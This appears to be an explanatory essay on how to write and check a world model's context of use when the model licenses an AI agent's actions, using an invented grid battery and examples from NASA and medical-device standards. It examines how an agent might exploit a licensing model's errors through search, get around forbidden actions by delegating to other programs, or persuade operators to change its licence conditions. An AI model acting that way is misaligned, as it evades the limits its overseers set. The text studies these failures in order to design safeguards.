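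Without the horizon *H*, one reader could take the question to cover the next few minutes and another could take it to cover all time. Hardly any system that keeps running could pass a test over all time, because the risk accumulates. Six dispatches a day make 2,190 a year, and if each independently carries the full tolerated risk, the chance of at least one harmful event is about 20 per cent in a year and 89 per cent in ten years. A horizon can also be too short for the action it covers. Heat from the core of a cell may keep warming its surface after the current stops, so if a schedule runs at full power to the last minute, the surface temperature could peak just after the four hours end. One remedy is to admit only schedules that leave the battery at rest for the final half hour.

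If nobody writes down *Q*, each reader assumes it refers to a different harm. The owner thinks of a fire, the grid operator of voltage, and the accountant of a trading loss. The world model has no output for a trading loss, so the calculation omits it, as if it could not happen. *Q* can include only harms that the model predicts, and the statement should specify which other harms it leaves out.

If the question omits ε, readers will either take it to require zero risk, which no battery meets, or decide for themselves what is tolerable. ε also needs a unit. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 per dispatch allows the invented battery about one harmful event every four and a half years, while the same figure per five-minute step allows more than ten a year. The earlier tolerance of 1 in 100,000 per five-minute decision allowed about one a year, even though it looked stricter than 1 in 10,000 per dispatch.

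### How NASA separates intended from permissible use

NASA relies on models more than most industries do because it often builds one-of-a-kind systems and can rarely test them fully in flight. Its *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which grew out of the inquiries that followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, sets 43 requirements. NASA's current handbook, NASA-HDBK-7009B (NASA, 2026), explains how to meet them. V&V 40, the medical-device standard, borrowed several concepts from the NASA standard.

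The handbook's Appendix F sets out five statements about the use of a model, in the order in which they arise.

| Statement | Meaning | The invented battery |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The expected purpose and application | Predict whether dispatches keep the cells and the feeder within their limits |
| Permissible use | The purposes that people have formally allowed | The six-part statement, cut back to what testing supports |
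| Proposed use | A specific application that someone wants | Tonight's dispatch, with 90 minutes at 40 MW |
| Accepted use | A proposed use that has passed an assessment | The same dispatch, after a check against the permissible use |
| Actual use | What people in fact use the model for | The record of what the system relied on the model to decide |

The intended use comes first and should be short and general. It covers what the model does, which parts of the real system it represents, in which environments, and what results to expect. NASA adds the intended domain of validation and the decisions the results will inform. The permissible use comes at the end of development. It depends on the intended use, the model's simplifications, assumptions and limits, and the conditions in which verification and validation succeeded.

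A designer should therefore fill in the six-part template twice, first as a draft that sets out what the engineers should test, and then as a final version that contains only what the tests supported. If the predictions turn out to be poor above 31 °C, for example, the upper limit in *E* drops to 31 °C. A designer who skips the second version in effect permits every intended use, whether or not the tests supported it. Designers are probably more tempted to do this with a world model, because people want to reuse the model. NASA accepts a broader intended use for reusable models, but calls the permissible uses "key to correct or appropriate use" when a model is for broad or general use.

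Rosenlund, Hällqvist and colleagues (2024), who work on large simulators at the aircraft maker Saab and Linköping University, make a related distinction in *Objectively Defined Intended Uses, a Prerequisite to Efficient MBSE*. A *coarse-grained* intended use states the purpose qualitatively, while a *fine-grained* one states it quantitatively and links it mathematically to the measures engineers use in validation. They would like to remove every requirement that needs subjective judgement, which isn't fully possible for a safety decision. A program can check a bound against 1 in 10,000, but a person has to decide that 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and that heat and voltage are the harms to count.

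Before anyone uses the model, a *use assessment* compares the proposed use with the permissible one. NASA suggests comparing the type of use, the model's assumptions, the range of its parameters and the accuracy of its outputs. Comparing assumptions can catch problems that comparing ranges misses. In the handbook's example, an airflow model treats air as a perfect gas, which works below the speed of sound and somewhat above it but can fail in the heat of a spacecraft's entry into a planet's atmosphere. The invented battery's world model has a similar weakness if it assumes that the cooling units run at their standard settings. When the agent changes those settings, that assumption fails, even though the outdoor temperature and the power may both stay within range.

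If a proposed use falls outside the permissible use, NASA's engineers can scale it back or accept the risk and proceed. An agent should only be able to scale it back, for example by proposing a gentler dispatch. A person must make any decision to exceed the permissible use, because otherwise the agent could waive its own limits.

### Limits, placards and learned models

A model usually produces results over a wider range than anyone has tested. NASA distinguishes a model's limits, beyond which it does not function correctly, from its domain of validation, which includes only conditions where its predictions compared well with reality. The program for the invented battery might return a temperature for any weather between −40 and 60 °C, but that doesn't show where its predictions are right. The statement should use the narrower boundary, the domain of validation.

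NASA regards this as the ideal but admits that research and exploration often take a model outside it. The underlying physics then becomes increasingly important, which is a problem for a learned world model because it may have no explicit physics to rely on.

When someone uses a model outside its permissible uses or tested conditions, NASA requires a *placard*, a warning on the model and its results. The placard must state which type of limit the user exceeded, by how much, and how this probably affects the results. NASA also requires explicit warnings to decision makers about things such as violated assumptions, known defects and waived requirements, each with at least a qualitative estimate of the impact.

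A placard for the battery might read: "Outdoor temperature 38 °C, 3 °C above the limit. The model probably underestimates cell temperature." An engineer who reads this can ask for another test, but a verifier that only compares a bound with a tolerance does not process the warning. For an agent, the warning has to be in a form that the licensing software can read, and the software should not license an action based on any prediction that carries a warning.

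Rosenlund and colleagues wanted machine-readable limits for a similar reason. Their simulators combine so many models that one user could hardly absorb all the documentation in a reasonable time. They propose storing a structured file with each model that states its *operational domain*, the inputs for which it is usable, so that software can check whether the model suits a task.

The usual way to write such a domain is to give a minimum and a maximum for each input, which makes a box. A box can misrepresent what the model can do. Suppose engineers have tested the battery model at 40 MW in mild weather and at 35 °C with low power. A box drawn around those tests also contains 40 MW at 35 °C, which is probably the hardest case. One alternative is a *convex hull*, the tightest shape without dents that encloses all the test points. It follows the tests more closely but is harder to read and can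 still enclose untested combinations. For two or three inputs, a plain rule such as "at most 25 MW above 30 °C" may work just as well.

NASA's advice on AI models fills part of the gap left by the FDA's 2023 guidance. NASA thinks the standard's approach should suit most cases where an AI model predicts how a real system responds. It expects the standard to be less applicable to other AI tools, such as chatbots and note-takers. A world model falls within the standard by this test, but the agent that proposes the dispatches may not.

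NASA recommends providing evidence that the training dataset is large enough, includes abnormal as well as normal circumstances, and is not so clean that the model fails on noisy readings. It also warns that developers of "open" models often publish the weights (the numbers the model learned) but not the training data, which can make evaluation difficult or impossible.

Some of this belongs in the statement itself. Suppose the battery's world model is a neural network trained to imitate a slower physical simulation. NASA notes that such a *surrogate model* has all the assumptions and limitations of the original, plus its own. If one of the simulation's assumptions is that the cells are fairly new, *S* has to exclude old cells, even though the network accepts readings from a battery of any age.

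### What a list of driving conditions leaves out

Designers of automated vehicles already write long lists of conditions. An *operational design domain* is the set of operating conditions in which a driving system is designed to function, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The international standard ISO 34503 gives developers a common way to describe one. It groups the conditions into scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. (Despite the similar name, an operational domain in the Saab work describes the inputs to a simulation.)

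The practice is a good model for *E*. Someone writing the battery's statement could go through the site in the same way and list the weather, the arrangement of switches on the feeder, the other generators connected to it and any maintenance work. NASA's list of validation scenarios adds some that are easy to forget, including emergencies, repairs, storage and transitions between modes.

A driving domain helps much less with *A*, because a car does little besides steer, accelerate, brake and signal. An agent with software tools can also affect the world through other people and other programs, and a list of roads and weather cannot describe those effects.

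Email is the simplest case. ISO 34503 treats connectivity as a condition, but that covers whether a signal is available, not what the agent writes. If the invented agent tells the grid operator that the battery will supply 40 MW at six o'clock, and the operator lets another generator shut down, the message can cause a shortage without changing anything inside the battery. A message can also undermine the answer about dispatches, because *E* assumes that the feeder stays in its usual arrangement. An agent that can persuade the operator to change that arrangement can alter the conditions that its own licence depends on.

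Purchases commit the owner to future actions. For example, an order placed this afternoon to deliver power at six tomorrow evening requires a dispatch that the system can't yet approve, because nobody knows how warm the cells or the weather will be. If the system refuses the dispatch tomorrow, the owner may have to pay for the shortfall.

An agent can get around a list of permitted actions by delegating. If *A* forbids the agent from changing the cooling settings but lets it give instructions to a maintenance program, the agent can ask that program to change them. The statement should count anything that a person or program does at the agent's request as part of the agent's plan.

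Slow effects are harder to write down because no single action causes them. Each dispatch wears the cells a little, and all 2,190 dispatches in a year may pass a four-hour test while the battery steadily becomes less predictable. A longer horizon for each dispatch would not help much, since most of the wear comes from the other dispatches. The designer needs a separate limit on total wear, such as a maximum for the energy that passes through the battery in a year, or a battery age beyond which the statement no longer applies.

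### A poor statement and a good one

A poor statement for the invented battery might read as follows:

> The world model supports the safe and efficient operation of the battery and related commercial activities under normal conditions.

This is only somewhat vague for a first draft of an intended use, which NASA wants to be general, but it is useless as a permission. "Supports" could mean that the model decides or merely advises. "Related commercial activities" includes the market orders, the emails and the deal with the factory. "Normal conditions" could exclude a heatwave or include one that comes every summer. The statement can't be verified, because no evidence could show it to be false.

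A good statement for the same battery is longer:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Role of the model | Its prediction decides whether the system sends a dispatch to the battery; no other evidence enters the decision |
| Plans, *A* | Schedules of 48 five-minute steps for the battery's controller, at most 40 MW in either direction, with the last six steps at rest, that the model approves |
| Starting states, *S* | Hottest sensor reading at most 35 °C; charge between 10 and 90 per cent; all cooling units at their standard settings; cells less than three years old |
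| Conditions, *E* | Outdoor temperature from −5 to 35 °C for the whole four hours; feeder in its usual switching arrangement |
| Horizon, *H* | Four hours from the first step |
| Harm, *Q* | Any cell above 45 °C, or feeder voltage more than 5 per cent from normal |
| Tolerance, ε | 1 in 10,000 per dispatch |
| Not considered | Smoke or dust in the cooling filters; long-term wear; financial loss |
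| Excluded | Everything not listed above, including market orders, email, changes to the cooling and requests to people or other programs |

The statement keeps separate ranges for temperature and power, so it includes full power at 35 °C. The designer has to find evidence for that combination or exclude it.

The second-to-last row follows NASA's recommendation to record any significant effects or environments that the uncertainty analysis left out. Its entry about smoke is useful because a reader might otherwise assume that "−5 to 35 °C" covers a day with wildfires nearby. NASA also suggests naming situations to avoid, which makes the intended use clearer. However, a list of exclusions can never be complete for an open-ended agent, so the last row relies on the word "everything" to set the limit and gives examples only to help the reader.

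The context of use includes only one of the agent's three tools, the battery controller, and only for schedules of the stated form. It excludes market orders because the model does not predict prices or what happens when the battery fails to deliver, and it excludes email because the model does not predict how a reader will respond.

This result is awkward for the owner because a battery that never trades earns very little. The agent can still prepare orders for a human trader to place. Alternatively, the designer could write a second statement for small orders, with a financial loss as *Q*, a horizon that lasts until delivery and a model of the market. The evidence about cell temperatures would add almost nothing to that statement, except to help estimate how often the battery will have to refuse a dispatch that the agent has already sold.

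## Checking that the evidence covers the stated context

The statement for the invented battery covers full-power dispatches when it is 35 °C outside. Suppose engineers have run 400 test dispatches at the site, all between October and April on days no warmer than 24 °C, and the model predicted the peak cell temperature to within 1 °C every time. The designer has to judge how relevant these results are to a July afternoon, which is a question of applicability.

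### Comparing the tests with the use

Pathmanathan, Gray and colleagues (2017) set out a step-by-step method for this judgement in *Applicability Analysis of Validation Evidence for Biomedical Computational Models*. They developed it for medicine, where testing a model's predictions directly in patients may be unethical, technically impossible or too expensive. The method starts from four descriptions, which the table gives for an implant that heats up in an MRI scanner and for the battery.

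| | Implant in an MRI scanner | Invented battery |
|---|---|---|
| Reality in the tests | The device in a tank of salt water, inside a single radiofrequency coil | 400 dispatches from October to April, at up to 24 °C |
| Model in the tests | The shape of the tank, with the device and the coil | The network, given the outdoor temperatures that engineers measured |
| Reality in the context of use | Patients of both sexes and many ages and builds, in a complete scanner | Any approved dispatch between −5 and 35 °C |
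| Model in the context of use | The same equations, with a virtual human body | The same network, given a weather forecast |

The analyst then works through the gaps:

1. List the parts of the model that stay the same. The implant model solves the same equations for electromagnetism and heat in both settings.
2. List the relevant differences between the two realities, and between the two versions of the model.
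3. For each difference in reality, ask whether each unchanged part of the model still holds. A patient is very different from a tank of salt water, but Maxwell's equations apply to both.
4. For each change to the model, explain why its predictions remain credible. The virtual body needs such an argument, and so does a new route for the device's lead.
5. If the output that matters in use differs from the one that engineers compared in the tests, justify the step from one to the other.
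6. Judge the applicability overall.

The arguments can draw on animal tests, results from older devices or established theory. The final judgement is still subjective, but a reviewer can now object to a particular step.

For the battery, the third step is the hardest because the unchanged part is the whole network. Its weights are the same in July as in February, but nobody has independent grounds for believing that they are right at 35 °C, whereas physicists have such grounds for applying Maxwell's equations to a human body. The fourth step reveals a less obvious problem, which is that the tests used measured temperatures while the working system relies on forecasts. Even an accurate network could approve a bad dispatch if the forecast is 4 °C too low. The engineers could repeat the comparison using the forecasts that the weather service issued before each test.

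V&V 40 addresses the same question with two applicability factors: the relevance of the *quantities of interest*, which are the model outputs that people use to answer the question, and the relevance of the validation activities to the context of use. Viceconti and colleagues warn that the quantity that matters may be impossible to measure. The battery has a mild form of this problem, because the statement defines harm as *any* cell exceeding 45 °C, but only some cells have a sensor. The designer therefore needs an argument, perhaps based on a few specially instrumented battery modules, about how much hotter the unmeasured cells get.

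### One rib-plate model in two contexts

*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* (Park and Lee, 2026) applies V&V 40 to a model of the titanium plates that surgeons use to fix broken ribs. The model simulates a standard bench test in which two rollers support a plate and two others bend it. Park and Lee give the model two contexts of use.

| | Context 1: longer plates | Context 2: curved plates |
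|---|---|---|
| Question | Do 10 or 12 holes instead of 8 make the plate perform worse in the bench test? | Can the model predict how 8-hole plates perform when they are already curved to fit a rib? |
| Role of the model | The only evidence | A supplement to bench tests |
| Influence and consequence | High and medium | Medium and medium |
| Acceptable error | Below 5 per cent | Below 10 per cent |
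| Result for the new designs | Predicted change below 0.2 per cent, with no physical test | Errors of up to 7 per cent against ten specimens |

The evidence for both contexts begins with flat 8-hole plates. Park and Lee bent five, discarded one that slipped, and compared the average of the other four with the simulation. They examined a single test condition. The errors in the five outputs ranged from 2.2 to 4.7 per cent, all within the 5 per cent limit.

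This agreement is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Park and Lee used the same bench tests in tuning the model and in judging it. They set the friction between plate and rollers at 0.1 because that value came closest to the test results. At 0.05, one output would have been 9 per cent too low, and at 0.3 it would have been 12 per cent too high.

They also checked whether the estimated uncertainty could explain each error, and two of the five outputs failed. One was bending strength, which is the yield force multiplied by a fixed length. Since the yield force passed, Park and Lee attribute this failure to how the measure is constructed. The other was the force needed to bend the plate by 10 millimetres, where the error was more than twice the uncertainty. They attribute this failure to the model's simplified treatment of metal that has begun to deform permanently. That matters little for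 the measures in the bench standard, which depend on behaviour up to the yield point, but it would matter if the context of use included badly bent plates.

Park and Lee had no bench tests of the longer plates in the first context, but they did have a physical argument. The standard sets the distance between the rollers by the screw holes near the middle, so adding holes lengthens the plate only outside the rollers and leaves the metal between them unchanged. The standard also lets testers treat plates of different lengths as one sample if they share a nominal cross-section. The physical argument is a good reason to expect almost no change in the test, and arguably a better one than the simulation. Even so, Park and Lee conclude that somebody would have to test the longer plates physically before a regulator could rely on simulation alone. They defined the first context without such a test,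 so the evidence doesn't yet support it.

In the second context, the modest change from flat to curved plates raised the largest error from 4.7 to about 7 per cent. That error was acceptable for a model that supplemented bench tests, but it would have exceeded the 5 per cent limit for a model used alone.

Park and Lee call the model's domain "intentionally narrow". It covers titanium plates of similar shape in this one bending test, and any extension needs further credibility work. They graded 23 credibility factors to reach that position. In a single afternoon, an open-ended agent can move into situations that differ far more than a curved plate does from a flat one, and it won't stop to run new validation tests.

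### A tuberculosis model that covers more than its tests

Some contexts of use go well beyond the validation tests from the start. *A Credibility Assessment Plan for an In Silico Model* (Curreli, Di Salvatore and colleagues, 2022) sets out how to assess a simulation of the immune system that predicts which dose of a new tuberculosis vaccine produces the strongest response. The vaccines are therapeutic, meaning that patients receive them alongside drug treatment.

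The first applicability factor causes no difficulty because the model predicts the concentration of interferon gamma, a signalling protein, and the validation data measure the same quantity. Curreli and colleagues acknowledge that the validation conditions only partly overlap with those in the context of use. The context covers new vaccines in general, but the data come from one trial of one vaccine, with 12 patients in each group that the plan uses. The trial enrolled people with latent infection, whereas the question of interest concerns patients affected by tuberculosis. The published trial supplies only two of the model's 22 inputs, age and weight, and the rest come from other literature.

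Curreli and colleagues accept this because the model's influence is low. Clinical trials will still decide the dose, and they would reveal a badly wrong choice. The researchers plan more extensive validation before anyone uses the model to reduce the number of people in trials. Their paper is a plan, so it doesn't show whether the model would pass even the modest tests they propose.

The battery's designer can't excuse a partial overlap in this way, because no trial comes between the prediction and the discharge.

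### How accurate learned world models are

A wide-scope world model may have to predict a robot's grasp, the output of a command and a customer's reply. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works that has not been peer reviewed, sorts such models by whether they must follow physical, digital, social or scientific laws. According to the survey, researchers test the vast majority of systems only on single-step accuracy or on overall success when nothing disturbs the task. A model can pass these tests and still respond wrongly when an agent changes its plan.

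**Physical settings.** Most of the measurements come from robotics. Researchers run a *policy*, the program that controls a robot, inside a world model and compare its success rate there with its real one. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports one of the best results, a correlation of 0.983 between predicted and real success rates for six policies, each evaluated on the same 90 sessions. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real runs per policy.

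These results are useful for choosing between policies, but they are not enough to support a licence. A constant bias does not affect correlation. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the time and the model predicts 40, 60 and 80, the correlation is still 1. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) reports a bias in this direction, with both of the world models it compared making tasks look easier than they were. Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. A model that wrongly passes ten sessions and wrongly fails ten others gets the success rate right, but a system that used it to license each session separately would have allowed ten failures.

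The optimism seems to be worst where accuracy matters most for a licence. The weaker models in the *PlayWorld* comparison tended to drift towards familiar outcomes, or to produce unrealistic ones, when a policy did something rare in their training data. In *DreamTrue* (2026), the comparison models showed robots completing grasps that had in fact failed. The new model cut the average error in success rates, measured against a conventional simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. That is a large improvement, but the battery's tolerance is 1 in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points.

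In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models on conditions where a small change in the scene sharply changes a policy's success rate. They varied one feature of a simulated scene at a time, such as the position, angle or size of an object, and picked 60 pairs of neighbouring conditions between which the success rate changed by at least 30 percentage points. The models understated the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2 per cent). In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100 per cent to zero, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

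Even the best model for each type of change often got the direction wrong. It was right in 68.5 per cent of cases for position, 59.0 for angle and 75.8 for size, while repeat runs of the simulator agreed with the original runs at least 95 per cent of the time. The best model for size was right in only 35.9 per cent of cases for angle, so accuracy on one kind of change is little evidence of accuracy on another. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with large changes, which makes their test harder than everyday use, but a licensing model has to find exactly where such changes occur. Their reference was itself a simulator, and they warn that their policies and tasks are a limited set.

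A video world model typically builds each prediction over several sampling steps, and using fewer steps makes it faster. According to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some models reversed the real ranking of two robot policies when they used only two steps. For an applicability analysis, reducing the number of steps therefore changes the model, even though the weights stay the same.

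In software settings, a tester can often run the command and compare the prediction with what happens. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained models on more than 10 million recorded interactions to predict how seven kinds of software environment respond, including terminals, websites and phones. They tested the models on real interactions that five leading AI models had produced on nine existing benchmarks, and scored each prediction against the true response on five dimensions. They report that their model significantly outperforms existing frontier models. These scores help rank world models, but they don't measure how likely a prediction is to miss a deleted file.

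The Qwen Team also see a use for world models where nobody can run the real operation because it is irreversible or the system is proprietary. A licence would be most valuable in those cases, but direct validation is also hardest. Their model accepts instructions that change the simulated conditions, such as to behave like a computer with a nearly full disk. These instructions are therefore part of the model, and a context of use should specify their exact wording.

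The model may also lack information it needs. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic system may be too large to fit into a prompt, so a fixed summary can leave out the fact that decides the outcome. For example, emptying a folder of old logs may be harmless on one server and disastrous on another where a program keeps its database in that folder. If the summary omits the database, the model receives the same input in both cases, so testing on the first server would provide no evidence about the second.

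A world model is hardest to validate when it predicts how people will behave. Chu and colleagues note that ethics limits social experiments and that behavioural data are noisy. They also note that the disturbance to test for is a change in another person's strategy, which existing benchmarks rarely include.

*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports that ordinary language models often misrepresent individuals and distort population statistics. It presents a specialised model, Chiron, whose training and evaluation data span 36 areas of behaviour and 78 social science experiments. In its developers' own evaluation, Chiron predicts individual behaviour up to 28.4 per cent better than leading language models, and its error in estimating the size of experimental effects is 82.2 to 94.3 per cent lower. These gains are relative. For example, a model whose accuracy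 rose from 50 to 64 per cent would have improved by 28 per cent but would still be wrong 36 per cent of the time.

*SocietyBench* (2026) has a test design closer to what a licence requires. It disguises real social events so that a model cannot simply reproduce a memorised outcome, and it scores *calibration*, which is whether, for example, events given a probability of 10 per cent happen about 10 per cent of the time. A rule that compares a predicted probability with a tolerance depends on calibration.

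### What trials alone can support

Suppose the designer ignores how the model works and simply counts safe dispatches. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 5 per cent when *p* is 1 in 10,000:

0.9999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

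About 30,000 trials without harm are therefore needed. A single harmful event raises the number to about 47,400. By the same formula, the battery's 400 dispatches support a harm rate below about 1 in 130. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) measures how well a model predicts the next state on 512 unseen samples per benchmark. Even if the samples were independent, a perfect score would only support an error rate below about 1 in 170.

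At six dispatches a day, the invented battery would need almost 14 years to complete 30,000 trials. But its context of use excludes cells three or more years old, so one battery can provide at most 6,570 relevant trials. The owner could pool the records of five or more identical batteries, but the trials might not be independent. Batteries in the same region go through the same heatwaves, and cells from one production batch can share a defect.

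The 30,000 trials also support only an average over the conditions in which they took place. If, as in the earlier example, 1 per cent of dispatches run above 33 °C and 1 in 200 of those causes harm, there is a 22 per cent chance that all 300 hot trials go well and the danger goes unnoticed. The designer therefore needs enough evidence from dispatches above 33 °C. The mix of test dispatches must also resemble the mix the agent will choose, which is hard to ensure when the agent searches for plans that the model approves.

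A wide context adds another difficulty. Suppose that 50 independent variables affect the outcome, each spread evenly over its range, and that the tests span 90 per cent of each range. This sounds thorough, but the tested ranges contain only

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent of the combined space. In roughly 199 situations out of 200, at least one variable will lie outside its tested range. With three variables, the figure would be 73 per cent.

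Even 0.5 per cent overstates the coverage, because it counts every combination inside the tested ranges as tested. If each variable had only a low and a high setting, there would be 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a quadrillion. The designer can establish the ranges with fairly few tests by testing each variable at its extremes, but could never test every combination.

### When structure makes up for missing tests

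Engineers certify complicated machines without running a quadrillion tests, so the number of tests can't be the only measure of coverage. They rely on knowledge of how the parts behave, which lets them use one test in place of many.

Known physics can show that a variable doesn't matter, as the argument about rib plates does for length, at least in that bending test. It can also identify the worst case. The battery's cells heat up more at high power and lose heat more slowly in warm air, so the hottest dispatch should be a long one at full power, from a warm start, on the hottest permitted day. If the cells stay well below 45 °C in a test of that dispatch, milder dispatches should be safe too. The argument needs care at low temperatures, because cold lithium-ion cells have higher resistance and so generate more heat.

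A learned model isn't guaranteed to follow any of this. Without running the battery, the engineers can feed the network millions of made-up inputs and check that its predicted peak temperature rises when the weather is hotter or the battery starts warmer. Any failure is a fault in the network, but even if it passes, they still need real measurements to establish that the predicted temperatures are right.

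Fewer combinations need testing if the system has independent parts. Suppose the 50 variables fall into ten groups of five, and each group affects its own part of the system without influencing the others. With two settings per variable, each group has 32 combinations, so 320 tests cover all ten groups. The coverage then depends mostly on the claim that the groups don't interact, which needs its own evidence. In the battery, for example, the heat of the cells can affect the voltage on the feeder if the cooling units draw enough power, even though the two look like separate problems.

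Independent protection can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a separate device cuts the power before any cell reaches 45 °C. Overheating then requires both a wrong approval and a device failure. If each happens at most 1 time in 100, and the two are independent, the combined rate is at most 1 in 10,000. About 370 trials of the model and 370 of the device, all without a failure, would support this with 95 per cent confidence, so 740 trials could replace 30,000. These trials are not enough if a heatwave can cause both failures, because the two are then not independent. The device also doesn't protect against unsafe voltage, which needs its own evidence.

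The amount of structure available depends on the setting. Software has plenty, because an engineer can read the source code and often try an action on a copy of the system first. There is much less structure to support predictions about people, such as whether the factory's manager will keep a promise. A context that mixes these settings needs a separate argument for each, because strong evidence about the battery's physics can't make up for weak evidence about the manager.

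For the invented battery, the engineers could enclose a few modules, warm the air around them to 35 °C and run the hardest permitted dispatches while monitoring the temperatures. Until they do, the upper limit in the statement should be 24 °C.

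## Allowing for an agent that searches for approved plans

Suppose the engineers run those hot tests, the model passes, and the upper limit in the statement goes back to 35 °C. The engineers chose the test dispatches themselves, but the agent can try thousands of schedules on the model and run the one that looks best. The tests are weak evidence about that schedule, because searching for attractive approved schedules tends to turn up ones where the model is wrongly optimistic.

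Researchers call this *model exploitation*. It requires no intent to deceive, since an agent searching for profitable schedules that the model approves will keep a good candidate even if the approval is wrong. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) therefore describes a planner as "an adversarial consumer of its own model."

### How a search makes rare errors likely

Suppose the model wrongly approves 1 candidate schedule in 10,000. If the agent draws 10,000 independent candidates, the chance that it meets at least one wrongly approved schedule is

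1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

or about 63 per cent. Whether it then runs such a schedule depends on how it chooses:

- If it picks one of the 10,000 at random, the risk is still 1 in 10,000.
- If all the wrongly approved schedules are among the 1 per cent with the highest scores, and it picks at random from that 1 per cent, the risk is about 1 in 100.
- If a wrongly approved schedule always scores higher than the rest, the risk is 63 per cent.

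The 63 per cent case is an extreme, but the invented battery tends towards it because schedules that overheat the cells usually run the battery hard, which is also how it makes money.

Searching also makes the error larger. Suppose many equally profitable schedules would all heat the cells to the same temperature, and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C. This would fit the 400 test dispatches, where no error exceeded 1 °C. If the agent picks the schedule with the lowest predicted temperature, its prediction will be too low by an average of 0.8 °C with 100 candidates, 1.2 °C with 10,000 and 1.5 °C with a million. With 10,000 candidates, the average error for the chosen schedule is larger than any error in the tests.

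In practice, candidate plans are rarely independent. Near-copies of one schedule give the agent fewer chances to come across an error than the same number of independent plans would. But an optimiser uses each result to decide where to search next, so it may reach an error much sooner than random sampling would.

A more accurate model reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality. It proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable once the set of policies includes continuous variations. The exceptions are cases where the ranking of policies is the same in the model as in reality, or where all policies score equally in either the model or reality. The proof shows only that a misranked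 pair of policies exists, and the difference between the two may be trivial.

The same paper therefore calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before a ranking error larger than ε becomes possible. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's transition probabilities for any state and action (measured as total variation distance). The safe horizon is

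H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If ε is 1, the most a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. An error of 1 per cent then allows an effective horizon of 11 steps. An effective horizon of 48 steps, the length of the battery's schedule, requires an error of at most 1 in 2,209 everywhere. Ordinary validation measures errors only at the points tested, so it can't show that the error is that small everywhere.

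### Longer searches and worse plans

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured what happens as a planner searches longer. They used released world models that predict features of future camera images. The standard planner draws 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. It runs for 30 rounds, drawing 9,000 candidates in total. After every round, the researchers ran the planner's current plan in a simulator.

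In the Wall task, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The success rate over 148 problems peaked at 56 per cent after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. The final plan at 30 rounds failed on 52 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.

To explain the decline, Tian and colleagues compared the predicted and true costs of 50 candidates from the same round. At round 10, an average of 85 per cent of the predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20, only 44 per cent was, so the planner was selecting mostly on the model's errors.

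The tests covered thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 per cent. These failures were missed goals in simulators, but a licensing model that misjudges which plans reach a goal could similarly misjudge which plans are safe.

A more powerful optimiser doesn't always exploit a world model more. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared gradient-based planners with planners that sample candidates. When planning ten steps ahead, every planner's predicted return was too high by a similar amount, from 2.05 to 2.19. The experimenters expected some overestimation because of how they had trained the estimate of future value. They found no evidence that their combined planner, which uses both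 gradients and sampling, exploited the model more than sampling did. The amount of exploitation therefore has to be measured for the particular agent and model, since it can't be inferred from the type of optimiser.

### Where the search takes place

An agent can exploit a model even if it never queries the model during operation. In a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, distinguish three ways of using a world model:

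- **Planning with a model.** An optimiser queries the model during operation to compare possible actions. The way it searches determines which parts of the model matter most.
- **Learning from imagination.** Developers train an agent on trajectories that the model generates. The agent may no longer need the model afterwards, but it can retain the model's biases.
- **Model-mediated evaluation.** The model tests or ranks agents without issuing actions. The value of the results depends on whether the model is independent enough of the agent and covers the relevant conditions.

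A system that approves schedules involves planning with a model if the agent can try several candidates. The other two uses, training and evaluation, can add to the problem. If the owner trained the agent in the same model that now approves its schedules, much of the search has already happened, so the agent might favour the kind of schedule the model gets wrong even if it submits only one per dispatch. Something similar happens if developers compare 50 versions of the agent in the model and keep the one with the highest score.

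*World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026) recommends training and evaluating agents mostly inside a world model, with occasional real trials that also improve the model. This has a clear safety benefit, because an agent learning by trial and error can do real damage to, say, a live bank account. But if the same model is used to train, evaluate and license the agent, a single error in the model can pass through all three stages. The owner of the battery should at least keep the licensing model out of training.

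### What the statement must add

The battery's statement admits schedules "that the model approves". This leaves out who chooses among them. Two agents could use the same model in the same weather and run very different schedules, so the statement needs further entries:

| Part | Entry for the invented battery |
|---|---|
| Agent | One named version with fixed weights and no memory of earlier approvals or refusals |
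| Objective | Revenue from the dispatch, less a fixed charge for wear |
| Search effort | At most 100 candidates per dispatch, counting all copies of the agent and all resubmissions |
| Access to the model | The answer "approved" or "refused", without predicted temperatures |
| Other uses of the model | None in training the agent or choosing between versions |

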